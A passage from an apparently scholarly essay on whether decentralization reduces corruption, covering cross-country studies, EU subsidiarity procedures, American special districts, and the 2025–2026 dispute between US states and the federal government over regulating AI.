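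Other theories are just as uncertain. Voters may know more about their local officials than about national ones, but reporters and watchdog groups usually pay more attention to the national government. Local governments that keep more of their tax revenue have a reason to let businesses grow, but an official may still prefer bribes because he can spend them however he likes, while tax revenue goes into a budget. Local elections make officials answer only to residents, so an elected sheriff could falsely fine passing motorists for speeding and take a share of the money.

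### Comparisons between countries

Since the theories conflict, economists turned to comparing countries. The five best-known studies measure different things, and their results seem to contradict one another.

In *The causes of corruption*, Treisman (2000) used ratings from business risk surveys and found that people perceived federations as more corrupt than unitary states. Gerring and Thacker (2004) similarly found that unitary and parliamentary governments tended to have less perceived corruption.

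Fisman and Gatti (2000), in *Decentralization and Corruption*, found the opposite pattern when they measured decentralization by public spending instead of constitutions. Countries where state and local governments accounted for a larger share of spending between 1980 and 1995 had better corruption ratings, even after controls for income, civil liberties and population. Gulsun Arikan found a similar association in 2004. She also examined whether smaller local units, which should compete harder for residents, had less corruption, but the results were inconclusive.

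*Political decentralization and corruption* (Fan, Lin and Treisman, 2008) used a World Bank survey from 1999 and 2000 that asked business managers about bribes instead of general impressions.

| Study | Sample | Measure of decentralization | Measure of corruption | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treisman | Dozens of countries | Federal constitution | Business risk ratings | Federations are more corrupt |
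| Fisman and Gatti | 57 countries | Lower governments' share of spending | Country risk rating, from 0 to 1 | A share 10 points higher goes with a score 0.07 lower |
| Arikan | Dozens of countries | Lower governments' share of spending, size of local units | Perception index | A higher share goes with less corruption |
| Gerring and Thacker | Dozens of countries | Unitary or federal government | Perception indexes | Unitary states are less corrupt |
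| Fan and colleagues | About 6,700 firms in 67 countries | Layers of government, local revenue, local staff and others | Managers' reports of bribery | One more layer lowers the chance that a firm never pays by 6.7 points |

### Why money and constitutions give opposite signs

The results for spending and constitutions can both be right because a country can have large local budgets without a federal constitution, as Denmark does. *Federalism, decentralisation and corruption* (Freille, Haque and Kneller, 2007) cites figures in which lower governments average 38 percent of public spending in federations and 22 percent in unitary states.

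Freille and colleagues examined local spending and federal constitutions together and found that a larger local share of spending was associated with less corruption, while a federal constitution was associated with more. These associations can offset each other. Suppose a federal constitution adds 8 points to a country's score on a 100-point corruption scale, and each additional percentage point of local spending removes half a point. The average federation would gain 8 points from its constitution and lose 8 because its local share is 16 percentage points higher than the average unitary state's. A simple comparison would show no difference between federations and unitary states, even though both features affected corruption.

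The two effects have a plausible explanation. A federal constitution can give states the authority to require their own permits and to resist national inspectors. Local spending in a unitary country may avoid both problems, since the center can still set rules and audit the accounts. But federations can keep some central monitoring too. In the United States, federal prosecutors often charge state and local officials with corruption.

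A few unusual countries could also explain why local spending is associated with less corruption and federalism with more. Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland are rich, historically Protestant and unitary, and have large local budgets and little corruption. Including them would produce both associations even if neither local spending nor federalism affected corruption. In a 2007 review, Treisman found that the association with spending weakened after controlling for religious traditions, and that the association with federalism disappeared as more countries were added. Neither association is therefore a safe basis for redesigning a government.

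### What firms report

About 69 percent of the managers in the World Bank survey said firms like theirs paid bribes at least occasionally. In Singapore, 90 percent said they never had to. Fan and colleagues estimated how features of each country's government changed the chance of each answer, from "never" to "always". They controlled for a firm's size, owners, exports and industry, and for national conditions such as income.

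The number of layers of government was most clearly associated with reported bribery. Firms in a country with six layers, such as Uganda, were about 32 percentage points less likely to report never paying bribes than similar firms in a country with two, such as Slovenia. They also reported spending a larger share of their sales on bribes. This fits the theory of stacked bribes, but when the researchers examined rich and poor countries separately, the pattern held only in the poorer ones.

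By contrast, firms reported less frequent bribery where local government revenue was a larger share of national income. If that share was 15 percent instead of 5 percent, the chance that a firm reported never paying bribes was about 14 percentage points higher. But firms didn't report spending a smaller share of their sales on bribes, so they may have paid less often without saving money. Higher central government revenue also went with less frequent bribery, so the benefit may come from giving any government a larger stake in economic growth, not from decentralization in particular.

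Bribery was more frequent in countries where local governments employed a larger share of public employees. In some comparisons, it was also more frequent where local units were smaller, contrary to the idea that officials in small places behave better because firms can easily leave. Federal constitutions and local elections had no clear effect in the main analysis, but when the number of layers of government was held constant, firms in federations reported less frequent bribery for some purposes.

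A check on bribery in the courts supports the study's findings. If bad government in general caused both many layers of government and frequent bribery, the number of layers should also predict bribery in the courts, but it didn't, and neither did local revenue or local staffing. This makes a hidden common cause less likely, although courts may differ from other offices in ways that would hide it.

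### Why the correlations may mislead

Perception indexes may partly record what experts already believe about the causes of corruption. Fan and colleagues report that factors such as democracy, press freedom and oil wealth explain almost 90 percent of the variation between countries in some indexes. Yet when income is controlled for, these factors have little relation to people's reported experience of bribery. The World Bank's index ranked Argentina and Macedonia about equally corrupt in 2000, but Argentines were three and a half times as likely to say that an official had recently asked for or expected a bribe. In the survey of firms, managers in France and Brazil reported similar rates of bribery, although the index rated France as much cleaner.

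Ratings based on perceptions may also miss local corruption. If people think national politicians are more corrupt than local ones, as the title of *Politicians at higher levels of government are perceived as more corrupt* states, a country's rating could improve when the same bribery moves from ministries to towns. When Fisman and Gatti replaced their main index with German exporters' estimates of how many deals involved kickbacks, the association with local spending was no longer statistically significant in the ordinary regression.

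Asking managers about bribes avoids some of this, but they may give answers that make them look honest. In *Measurement and Research Methods Biases in Corruption Research*, Delios, Malesky and colleagues warn about this problem in the survey data that business researchers commonly use. The World Bank's interviewers asked about firms "in your line of business" to make an honest answer safer. Even so, in a quarter of the countries, nobody answered the question about how much firms paid.

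Corruption may also shape decentralization. Central officials who profit from bribes may refuse to share their budgets. Corrupt rulers may create extra layers of government to give their allies jobs, and officials busy collecting bribes may collect less tax. Any of these would produce some of the observed patterns even if decentralization had no effect on corruption.

Fisman and Gatti tried to solve this with an instrument, something that affects decentralization but has no other way of affecting corruption. They used the origin of each country's legal system, reasoning that civil law favors central rules more than English common law does. In their data, state and local governments accounted for 21 percent of spending in countries with British legal origins and 12 percent in countries with French ones. Using only the variation in decentralization that legal origin predicted, they estimated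 that a state and local share 10 points higher lowered a country's corruption score by about 0.11, compared with about 0.07 without the instrument.

The instrument predicts decentralization less well than researchers now usually want. Its F-statistic, which measures the strength of that prediction, is 8.33, while a common rule of thumb requires at least 10. A more serious problem is that British institutions may reduce corruption by other means, such as independent courts, and Fisman and Gatti's method would wrongly attribute that reduction to decentralization. Treisman found that a history of British rule was associated with lower perceived corruption. Fisman and Gatti found no conflict when they tested whether the different legal traditions gave consistent estimates, but this test can't detect a flaw that all the estimates share.

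The larger estimate is a reason for caution, because if corrupt central officials had been blocking decentralization, correcting for this should have reduced the apparent benefit of decentralization. Errors in the spending data could be a less worrying explanation, since they tend to make real effects look weaker in an ordinary regression. The published results can't show whether this explanation is right.

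### Changes over time and the conditions that matter

Researchers can learn little by following the same countries over time, because countries rarely become federal or add a layer of government, and the subnational share of government spending usually changes slowly. Fisman and Gatti therefore averaged 16 years of data into one observation per country. Freille and colleagues had corruption ratings going back to 1975 but almost no comparable history for decentralization, and the set of countries reporting spending shares kept changing.

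*Tying decentralization and income redistribution to fight corruption* (2023) uses a panel of rich and poor countries from 1980 to 2016. Fiscal and administrative decentralization didn't reduce corruption by themselves, but they were associated with lower corruption once the analysis let their effects vary with income inequality. The association was stronger where incomes were more equal. This fits the theory that rich residents capture local governments more easily where incomes are unequal. But inequality changes slowly and is correlated with other features of a country, such as schooling and trust, so it may not be the condition that matters.

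Political parties may matter too. Ruben Enikolopov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found in 2007 that a larger local share of revenue was associated with less corruption in developing countries with older parties and more corruption in those with younger ones. An established national party has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to discipline a corrupt mayor. The result held for the World Bank's corruption index but not for Transparency International's.

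A free press could make local officials easier to monitor. In 2010, Christian Lessmann and Gunther Markwardt reported that decentralization was associated with less corruption in countries with a free press and more in countries without one. Evidence from Brazil, where the national government began using a lottery in 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit and published the results, supports part of this explanation. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that voters punished corrupt mayors more when the results came out before an election, especially in towns with local radio. Because the lottery decided which towns had published audits by election day, this finding is more convincing than a comparison of countries with and without a free press. It shows that voters use information about local corruption, but not that centralizing Brazil would increase corruption.

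Newer studies don't necessarily measure corruption better. Trandafir and Iacob (2026), in *The Effect of Fiscal Decentralization on Corruption*, examine Romania's eight development regions but build their corruption index from the economic part of a country risk rating. By that measure, a region could seem less corrupt because its economy had strengthened, even if its officials took just as many bribes.

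*Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (Mugellini, 2021) uses meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, to examine public-sector reforms in general, taking account of the type of reform, the type of corruption and national income. A similar analysis of decentralization could show how much of the disagreement between studies comes from their methods, but it wouldn't remove a bias that the studies share.

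### Loggers and truck drivers in Indonesia

Indonesia gave its districts much more authority after President Suharto fell in 1998, and many then split, raising the number of districts from 292 in 1998 to 483 in 2008. District officials could allow more logging than national rules permitted, so the splits gave illegal loggers more officials to bargain with.

In *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics* (2012), Robin Burgess and four coauthors studied the effects of splitting districts. They used satellite images from 2001 to 2008 to measure annual forest loss, including in zones where logging was illegal. Because districts split at different times, they could compare changes in provinces that had just gained a district with changes in others. Each additional district increased deforestation in its province by about 8 percent and lowered local timber prices by about 3 percent.

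These results match the theory's prediction that when rival offices sell the same permit, the price falls and the quantity rises. A survey of what loggers paid per tree might have made decentralization seem to reduce corruption. The satellite images showed the damage directly, though not the bribes. Weak policing in new districts could also have put more timber on the market and lowered its price, so the price data alone can't establish that competition between officials was the cause.

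Deforestation also increased before local elections, which suggests that elections gave officials another reason to permit logging. At first there was less logging in districts with more oil and gas revenue, but this difference disappeared as new leaders took office. Giving local governments another source of money may therefore reduce illegal income only temporarily.

Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron found evidence of stacked bribes in Aceh, a province where the government had fought a separatist rebellion. Police officers and soldiers at checkpoints demanded money from truck drivers, who had to pass every checkpoint to finish a trip. Observers who rode on 304 trips recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. After a peace agreement in 2005, the government withdrew many of its forces, and the number of checkpoints fell. Officers at the remaining checkpoints then asked for more, but drivers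 paid less in total.

The permit example follows the same pattern. If the number of required offices falls from five to two, each remaining office raises its bribe from 17 to 33, but the total falls from 83 to 67. The withdrawal from Aceh didn't change how decentralized Indonesia was, so it supports the theory of how bribes add up but doesn't show that federations have more bribery.

### Audits in 608 villages

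In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken also tested two ways of preventing theft from local projects in 608 Javanese villages, each about to build a road with money from a national program. Some villages were told that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit them, while the others faced about a 4 percent chance of an audit. In a separate part of the experiment, some villages distributed hundreds of invitations to public meetings where officials had to account for the money. Some of these villages also handed out anonymous comment forms.

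To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the quantity of materials, while researchers checked local prices and asked villagers about wages. The researchers then compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. Making audits certain reduced the missing share of spending from roughly 28 percent to about 20 percent. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but had little effect on total theft. They reduced theft of wages, which workers could notice, but not of materials, which made up most of the cost.

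The audits did not eliminate corruption, and some of it seems to have changed form, since project officials in audited villages hired more of their relatives. Villagers might also learn over time what auditors fail to notice. But evidence from Brazil suggests that audits can have lasting effects. Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that towns previously chosen by lottery for an audit had about 8 percent less corruption when auditors returned.

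In Olken's experiment, outside audits reduced theft from road projects that villages managed. Villages managed the roads in every group, so the experiment doesn't show that central control is better than local control. The result favors letting towns decide what to build while an agency with no stake in the project checks the accounts. The agency must be honest, which a corrupt national government may be unable or unwilling to ensure.

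### Designs that would settle more

A government planning to build roads in 800 towns could decide by lottery whether the town or a national ministry manages each project, and use a second lottery to guarantee audits for half the projects in each group. If engineers measured the missing materials as Olken did, the results would separate the effect of local control from that of outside monitoring. Local control might reduce theft only when projects are audited, or audits might make it irrelevant who manages the project.

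To test the theory of stacked bribes, a government could replace several required approvals with a single permit in randomly chosen districts. In other districts, it could let applicants choose which office to use. Researchers would have to record how much applicants paid, how many got permits, and whether officials approved dangerous projects, because a fall in bribes could hide worse damage, as it might have in Indonesia's forests.

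Some countries let towns keep more tax revenue once their population passes a fixed threshold. Towns just above and below the threshold should otherwise be similar, so random audits of both could test whether giving towns a larger stake in local growth makes officials more honest. Researchers would first need to check that towns don't manipulate their population counts or gain other powers at the same threshold.

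Researchers can test the effects of parts of a federal constitution, such as extra permits or limits on national audits, but no government will adopt a whole one at random. Estimates of federalism's overall effect on corruption will therefore probably continue to depend on comparisons among a small number of very different countries.

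## Which level and what kind of body should hold a task

Neither local nor national officials are reliably more honest, so a government's designers have to assign its tasks one by one. For each task, they must choose both a level, such as the city or the nation, and a kind of body. The body can be a general-purpose jurisdiction with many functions, such as a state, or a task-specific jurisdiction with one, such as a water district. Subsidiarity favors the lowest adequate level, but it doesn't determine which kind of body should hold the task.

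### From a papal letter to a treaty

Simon (2023) traces the idea of subsidiarity back to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, but its modern form comes from Catholic social teaching. In 1931, while Mussolini was bringing Italy's unions and youth groups under fascist control, Pope Pius XI wrote in the encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* that it is an injustice to give a larger association what smaller ones can do for themselves. He was thinking of families, guilds and other private associations as well as governments. He also wanted the state to keep the tasks it alone can do, which he listed as "directing, watching, urging, restraining."

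The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 applied the principle to the European Union and its member states. It now stands in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. In a few areas, such as customs duties, only the Union may legislate. Elsewhere it may act only if a proposal passes two tests:

- The member states can't sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally.
- The Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action.

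A dispute over medicines shows how much room these tests leave for disagreement. In 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed common rules against medicine shortages. The Swedish parliament and the French Senate objected to binding rules for countries whose own systems worked well. A shortage in several countries at once is a good reason for common action, but it doesn't settle how far that action should go.

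Both tests are also about who can do a task effectively, not who is likely to abuse it. A provincial government may run hospitals well and still jail its critics. One can argue that such a province fails to provide justice adequately, but then subsidiarity favors moving that task to a higher level of government. The principle therefore guards against needless centralization, but only indirectly against abuse.

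### Eighteen votes out of fifty-four

Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, national parliaments have been able to object to a draft EU law before it passes. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* describes most of the procedure:

1. National parliaments receive the draft and have eight weeks to respond.
2. A parliament that thinks the draft violates subsidiarity sends a "reasoned opinion" explaining why. Each country has two votes. A parliament with one chamber casts both, and in a parliament with two chambers each casts one.
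3. The 27 countries have 54 votes in all. If objections reach one third, or 18 votes, they trigger a "yellow card", and the Commission must review its draft. On police and criminal justice, the threshold is one quarter, which is 13.5 votes, so it takes 14.
4. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, a majority of the votes, at least 28, triggers an "orange card". If the Commission still keeps its draft, a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament or 55 percent of the governments in the Council can reject it on subsidiarity grounds.

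After a yellow card, the Commission may keep, amend or withdraw the draft, as long as it gives reasons. National parliaments can therefore delay and embarrass the Commission but can't veto its proposals. They have issued three yellow cards and no orange cards since 2009, according to a resolution of the European Parliament (2025). At the time of the second and third yellow cards, the Union had 28 members, whose parliaments had 56 votes in total.

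| Year | Draft law | Votes against | Votes needed | Commission's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Right to strike across borders | 19 | 18 | Withdrew it | No law |
| 2013 | European Public Prosecutor's Office | 18 | 14 | Kept it | Adopted by 20 countries in 2017 |
| 2016 | Pay of workers posted abroad | 22 | 19 | Kept it | Became law in 2018 |

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2012 without accepting the parliaments' objection. The European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism* explains that the proposal was unlikely to win enough political support. It needed the consent of every government, so it might well have failed even without the parliaments' yellow card.

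In 2013, the Commission kept its plan for a prosecutor who would investigate fraud against the EU budget. Governments bargaining in the Council later gave national prosecutors a larger role in the plan. Objecting countries such as Hungary and Sweden could stay out because a treaty provision lets some members go ahead without the rest.

The 2016 objections came from parliaments in ten eastern countries and Denmark. Under the draft, workers whom a firm sent temporarily to another member state would be covered by that state's pay rules, which threatened the wage advantage of eastern firms. Posting workers abroad is a cross-border matter by definition, so subsidiarity was a weak ground for the complaint. The parliaments were mostly using the procedure to oppose a policy that would lose their countries business.

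### Why parliaments seldom object

Objections from national parliaments are rarer than in 2013. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts 84 reasoned opinions in 2013, none in 2019 and 14 in 2024. The most contested draft in 2024, on a common base for corporate taxes, drew 6 votes against it.

Portfolio's *Orbán Viktor és a Fidesz hangos kritikusa volt Brüsszelnek* (2026) reports that national parliaments sent the Commission 453 opinions of all kinds in 2025, up from 252 the year before. Of these, 258 concerned drafts open to a subsidiarity objection, but only 18 of those, or 7 percent, raised one. The plan to phase out Russian gas drew the most votes against it, with four from Hungary and Slovakia. According to IPEX, the parliaments' shared database, nine parliaments or chambers sent the 18 objections, and four of these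 came from the French Senate.

Few objections could mean that the procedure works. A Commission that fears a yellow card may drop a doubtful proposal before anyone sees it, and the figures would not record this. But cards would be rare even without such restraint. If each of the 27 parliaments had an independent 10 percent chance of objecting, nine or more would object to fewer than one draft in a thousand. A card therefore requires a grievance that many parliaments share, or coordination within eight weeks.

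Weingast's argument about clear lines helps explain why parliaments find it hard to coordinate. They can all see whether a deadline has passed, but they can easily disagree about whether the Union would achieve something "better". Most also have an easier way to influence the law, because the majority in a national parliament usually supports the government, which votes on the law in the Council. Parliaments seem to prefer making general comments on policy. Between 2023 and 2025, their opinions on drafts open to a subsidiarity objection fell from 282 to 258, while their other opinions rose from 120 to 195.

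The European Parliament considers the procedure too cumbersome and wants to extend the deadline to 12 weeks. National parliaments have also asked for a lower threshold for yellow cards, but Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission thinks this would require amending the treaties. A lower threshold might not help much, because no proposal in 2024 or 2025 would have come close even if 14 votes had been enough for every draft.

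Courts have done little to enforce subsidiarity so far. In the three decades after the Maastricht Treaty, the EU's Court of Justice never struck down a law for violating it. In 2024, France's National Assembly became the first national chamber to sue on this ground, over an asylum law, and the case was still pending in September 2025.

On this record, the procedure is a weak restraint. No card has clearly stopped a law that most governments wanted. The Commission is limited instead by its need for governments to approve its laws and for national officials to carry most of them out.

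### A state and a water district

Subsidiarity might place water supply at the level of a river valley, but it doesn't determine whether the valley should have a government of its own or only a water board. *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, 2003) compares the two designs on four dimensions.

| | General-purpose jurisdiction: California | Task-specific jurisdiction: a water district |
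|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Many, including schools, police, roads and courts | One, the supply of water |
| Membership | Each resident belongs to one state, and states don't overlap | Residents may belong to several districts with different borders |
| Levels | A few, such as nation, state, county and city | No fixed number, since a district may cover a street or several counties |
| Permanence | Borders and powers change rarely | People can create, alter or dissolve it as needs change |

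A country with fifty states has few enough governments that their leaders can avoid confusion by negotiating with one another. Task-specific bodies are too numerous for that, so they work best when their tasks barely affect each other, as with a library board and a mosquito control district. A water district and a city that wants to build 10,000 houses still have to coordinate, because the houses will need water.

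Hooghe and Marks see general-purpose governments and task-specific bodies as complements. Task-specific bodies usually operate within a framework provided by general-purpose governments, as the water districts near Los Angeles did under California's laws and courts.

### What voters can watch

An election for governor combines schools, taxes, policing and roads in a single choice. Parties and reporters have good reason to follow an office with so much power. But combining the issues protects officials who misbehave on matters that few voters put first. A voter who dislikes the governor's road contracts may still support him because of his school policy.

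Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argue in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003) that a regulator who faces voters on one issue has to please consumers, while a governor who appoints regulators can please the utilities and win on other issues. They compared American states that elect their utility regulators with states where politicians appoint them. Residential electricity prices were lower where voters chose the regulators, which fits the argument.

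Each additional body also needs someone to watch it, and nothing limits how many there can be. The US Census Bureau counts governments every five years. Its latest count, for 2022, included 39,555 special districts, up from 12,340 in 1952. These are mostly task-specific bodies for things like water, fire protection or cemeteries. Special districts now slightly outnumber the country's 38,736 counties, cities and townships. School districts, which the bureau counts separately, fell from 67,355 to 12,546 over the same period as states merged them.

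### Many districts, one taxpayer

Christopher Berry argues in *Imperfect Union* (2009) that task-specific governments overtax people for the same reason that boats overfish a lake. Several districts tax the same people, and each gives more weight to the benefits of its own spending than to how much it adds to the total tax burden. Few people vote in district elections, often fewer than one in ten, and those who do tend to be people with a special interest in the service, such as its employees and heaviest users.

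In a hypothetical town, four equal groups each care about a different service. The first dollar spent on a service brings its users $2 of benefit, and the benefit of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at a budget of $100. A council that weighs everyone's costs and benefits spends $50 on each service, because the next dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. If each service instead has its own district, where only its users vote, they set the budget at $87.50. They pay a quarter of the district's taxes, so they keep spending until another dollar brings them only 25 cents of benefit.

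Total taxes rise from $200 to $350, and each group's net gain falls from $25 to about $11. Every group would be better off if all four districts cut back, but none gains by cutting its own service alone. Officials who each demand a bribe from the same shopkeeper face the same problem. The example overstates the council's advantage, though, because council members can also overspend by trading votes for one another's favorite projects.

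In *Piling On* (2008), Berry tested the argument on American counties. Counties with more overlapping governments had larger local public sectors, and he estimated the effect at roughly 10 percent of local revenue. Sarah Anzia's *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* (2011) supports the claim about turnout. School districts that held elections on separate dates, when few people vote, paid experienced teachers over 3 percent more than districts that voted on the same day as national or state elections. Higher pay may also attract better teachers, so this is evidence of organized groups' influence but not necessarily of waste.

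Other studies are less critical of single-purpose governments. In *Searching for Leviathan* (1987), Michael Nelson found that American states with more general-purpose local governments had smaller public sectors, while the number of single-purpose governments had no clear relationship with public sector size. In *Governing the Tap* (2009), Megan Mullin compared water policies under cities and special districts and concluded that specialization helps most when a problem is mild. A city council pays attention to water during a severe drought anyway, but a water board also does so in ordinary years.

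Berry's estimate may also partly reflect what residents want. People who value parks and libraries may create districts to provide them and willingly pay the extra tax. Higher tax bills would then be a sign of demand, and higher costs for the same service would be better evidence of abuse.

### Votes by the acre

American law lets some task-specific bodies depart from equal voting. General-purpose local governments must give each person's vote roughly equal weight, but the Supreme Court made an exception for a California water storage district in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973). Only landowners could vote, and each had one vote per $100 of assessed land value. The Court reasoned that the district had a narrow purpose and mainly affected landowners, who paid for it.

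One farming company, J. G. Boswell, held enough votes to choose most of the board. In his dissent, Justice William O. Douglas described the consequences during a 1969 flood. The board set aside a plan to divert water into another lake bed, where Boswell leased farmland, although the rising water threatened district residents, who had no vote on the decision.

A single task can be enough to endanger people's homes, even for a district that could not have jailed its critics or closed their newspapers. The legal reason for denying these residents a vote was that the district's task was narrow.

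### Swiss communes with a single task

In *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe* (1999), Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger call for more task-specific governments, which they call "functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions." Each would perform one task over whatever territory suits that task, and several could serve the same place. Communities, and in some cases individuals, could leave one jurisdiction and join another without moving. Each jurisdiction could tax its members directly, and they would elect its leaders and vote on important questions.

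Leaving would then be much easier than in Tiebout's model. A town dissatisfied with its school authority could switch to another and keep its police and roads, and its residents would not have to move. The power to tax matters too, because a body that depends on grants answers to whoever pays them.

Frey and Eichenberger's main working example is the Swiss canton of Zurich. Besides its ordinary communes, it had separate school communes, church communes and small civil communes that supplied services such as water and electricity. Many of them set their own taxes, and their members voted on budgets. Such bodies can clearly function for generations, but it is harder to tell whether they function better than ordinary communes, since Swiss voters decide the budgets of those too. Many school communes have since merged with the ordinary ones, so their residents evidently didn't find a separate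 body essential.

The churches come closest to real competition, because individuals in Zurich can leave one and stop paying its tax. By 2022, about a third of Swiss residents belonged to no religion. Individual exit suits services that a body can withhold from those who don't pay. A church can stop serving someone who leaves, but a flood control district can't stop protecting a single house. For services like flood control, a whole town has to leave together, including the minority who would rather stay.

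### Matching the body to the abuse

General-purpose jurisdictions are more useful than single-purpose ones against a national leader who tries to usurp power. Illinois could contest the deployment of troops, and a state or large city can also sustain an opposition party, neither of which a cemetery district can do. But holding many powers also makes a governor dangerous if he is the usurper, so some tasks are safer outside his control. Counting votes is the clearest example, as Brazil's separate electoral court showed in 2022.

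A task-specific body can also escape control. Robert Moses led New York's Triborough bridge authority from 1934 to 1968. Toll revenue and contracts with bondholders gave him money that mayors couldn't easily control, and he used it to shape much of the city. Independence is safest when the task brings in little money or when judges and auditors can examine how the body carries it out.

The risk of extraction depends largely on who notices the cost. People who get a monthly water bill can compare it with the next town's, and a single-task body gives them someone specific to blame. Where the cost is a small addition to a property tax and only insiders vote, a council with a contested election is probably safer. But voters don't always watch a general-purpose government closely either. In 2005, fewer than 400 voters in Bell, California, approved a charter that freed the city from state limits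 on council pay. The city manager's salary later reached nearly $800,000.

A minority faces the greatest danger from a hostile general-purpose government, because the same majority controls the schools, police and courts. Splitting those tasks among bodies with different borders can prevent that majority from controlling all of them. But when borders are easy to redraw, people can also use them to exclude others. EdBuild, an American research group, counted 73 communities that left larger school districts between 2000 and 2019, and many were whiter and richer than the districts they left. Splitting tasks therefore protects minorities only if a higher government guarantees their vote and reviews new boundaries.

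Researchers could test much of this by comparing places that narrowly voted to give a service its own district with places that narrowly refused. They would need to record each service's cost and quality, who won the contracts, and how the service treated residents with little say in elections.

A second comparison could separate the effects of specialization and low turnout. A 2015 California law made many local bodies with unusually low turnout move their elections to statewide dates. If both special districts and cities moved, researchers could compare their pay and contracts before and after the change. If the districts' costs fell toward the cities' once more people voted, reformers could keep the districts and change their election dates. If the gap remained, Berry's shared tax base would be the likelier cause, and merging districts would make more sense.

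## American states and Washington contest the regulation of AI

Several American states have passed laws on artificial intelligence, and since 2025 federal officials have repeatedly tried to override them. The dispute is about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. It tests the earlier views on two kinds of power, because states might restrain both Washington and frontier developers, the organizations that train some of the most capable AI models of the day.

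### Federal attempts without a statute

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. State lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties objected, as did consumer groups. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The Trump administration then used measures that didn't need a vote in Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts:

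1. On December 11, 2025, Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force devoted entirely to contesting state AI laws in court. If the administration judged a state's AI laws "onerous", the order also denied that state some federal broadband money, namely the part that isn't used to build networks.
2. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."
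3. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under it, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

None of these displaces a state law by itself. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, and agency regulations can have the same effect if Congress gave the agency that authority. An executive order only instructs federal officials. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and a state that loses broadband money keeps its law. The framework is a request to Congress. The commission's statement, even in final form, would be an agency's opinion about the law, which courts could reject. On November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast described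 a court ruling on the task force's or the commission's theory as still to come.

### Pressure on single states

Federal pressure can affect state law even without the power to preempt it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and required companies to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and the legislature had already postponed it.

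In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In a letter of February 12, 2026, the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

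These events resemble Weingast's coordination game, in which a central government does better by attacking one state than by attacking all of them. The ten-year ban threatened every state and met broad resistance, while Colorado and Utah faced pressure mostly alone. But with only two cases, each with local causes, we can't conclude that isolation is why one state weakened its law and the other passed none.

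Resistance to preemption is also more bipartisan than the lawsuits against the second Trump administration. On June 16, 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter asking Congress to drop a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). This supports Madison's expectation that officials will defend their state's authority even against their own party. But the signers were fewer than 3 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, and signing a letter is much easier than giving up federal money.

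### What three states require of frontier developers

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

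New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026. Its main addition, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, is a requirement for independent audits.

Supporters of state action describe states as laboratories that try out policies for the rest of the country. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which borrows from these three laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's rules for developers' safety plans closely follow the state laws, and IAPP notes that it expands the audit requirement from Illinois. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would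 "elevate" leading state laws to national standards.

When the draft appeared, the states had given Congress legal language and shown that laws regulating AI could pass, but they had produced hardly any evidence that those laws made AI safer. California's law had been in force for five months, New York's had not taken effect, and Illinois lawmakers had only just passed theirs.

### A ceiling or a floor

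A federal ceiling stops states from imposing stronger rules than the national one, while a federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The table shows the deadline that would apply in three imaginary states if Congress required developers to report a serious incident within 15 days.

| The state's own rule | No federal law | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within 3 days | 3 days | 3 days | 15 days |
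| Report within 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
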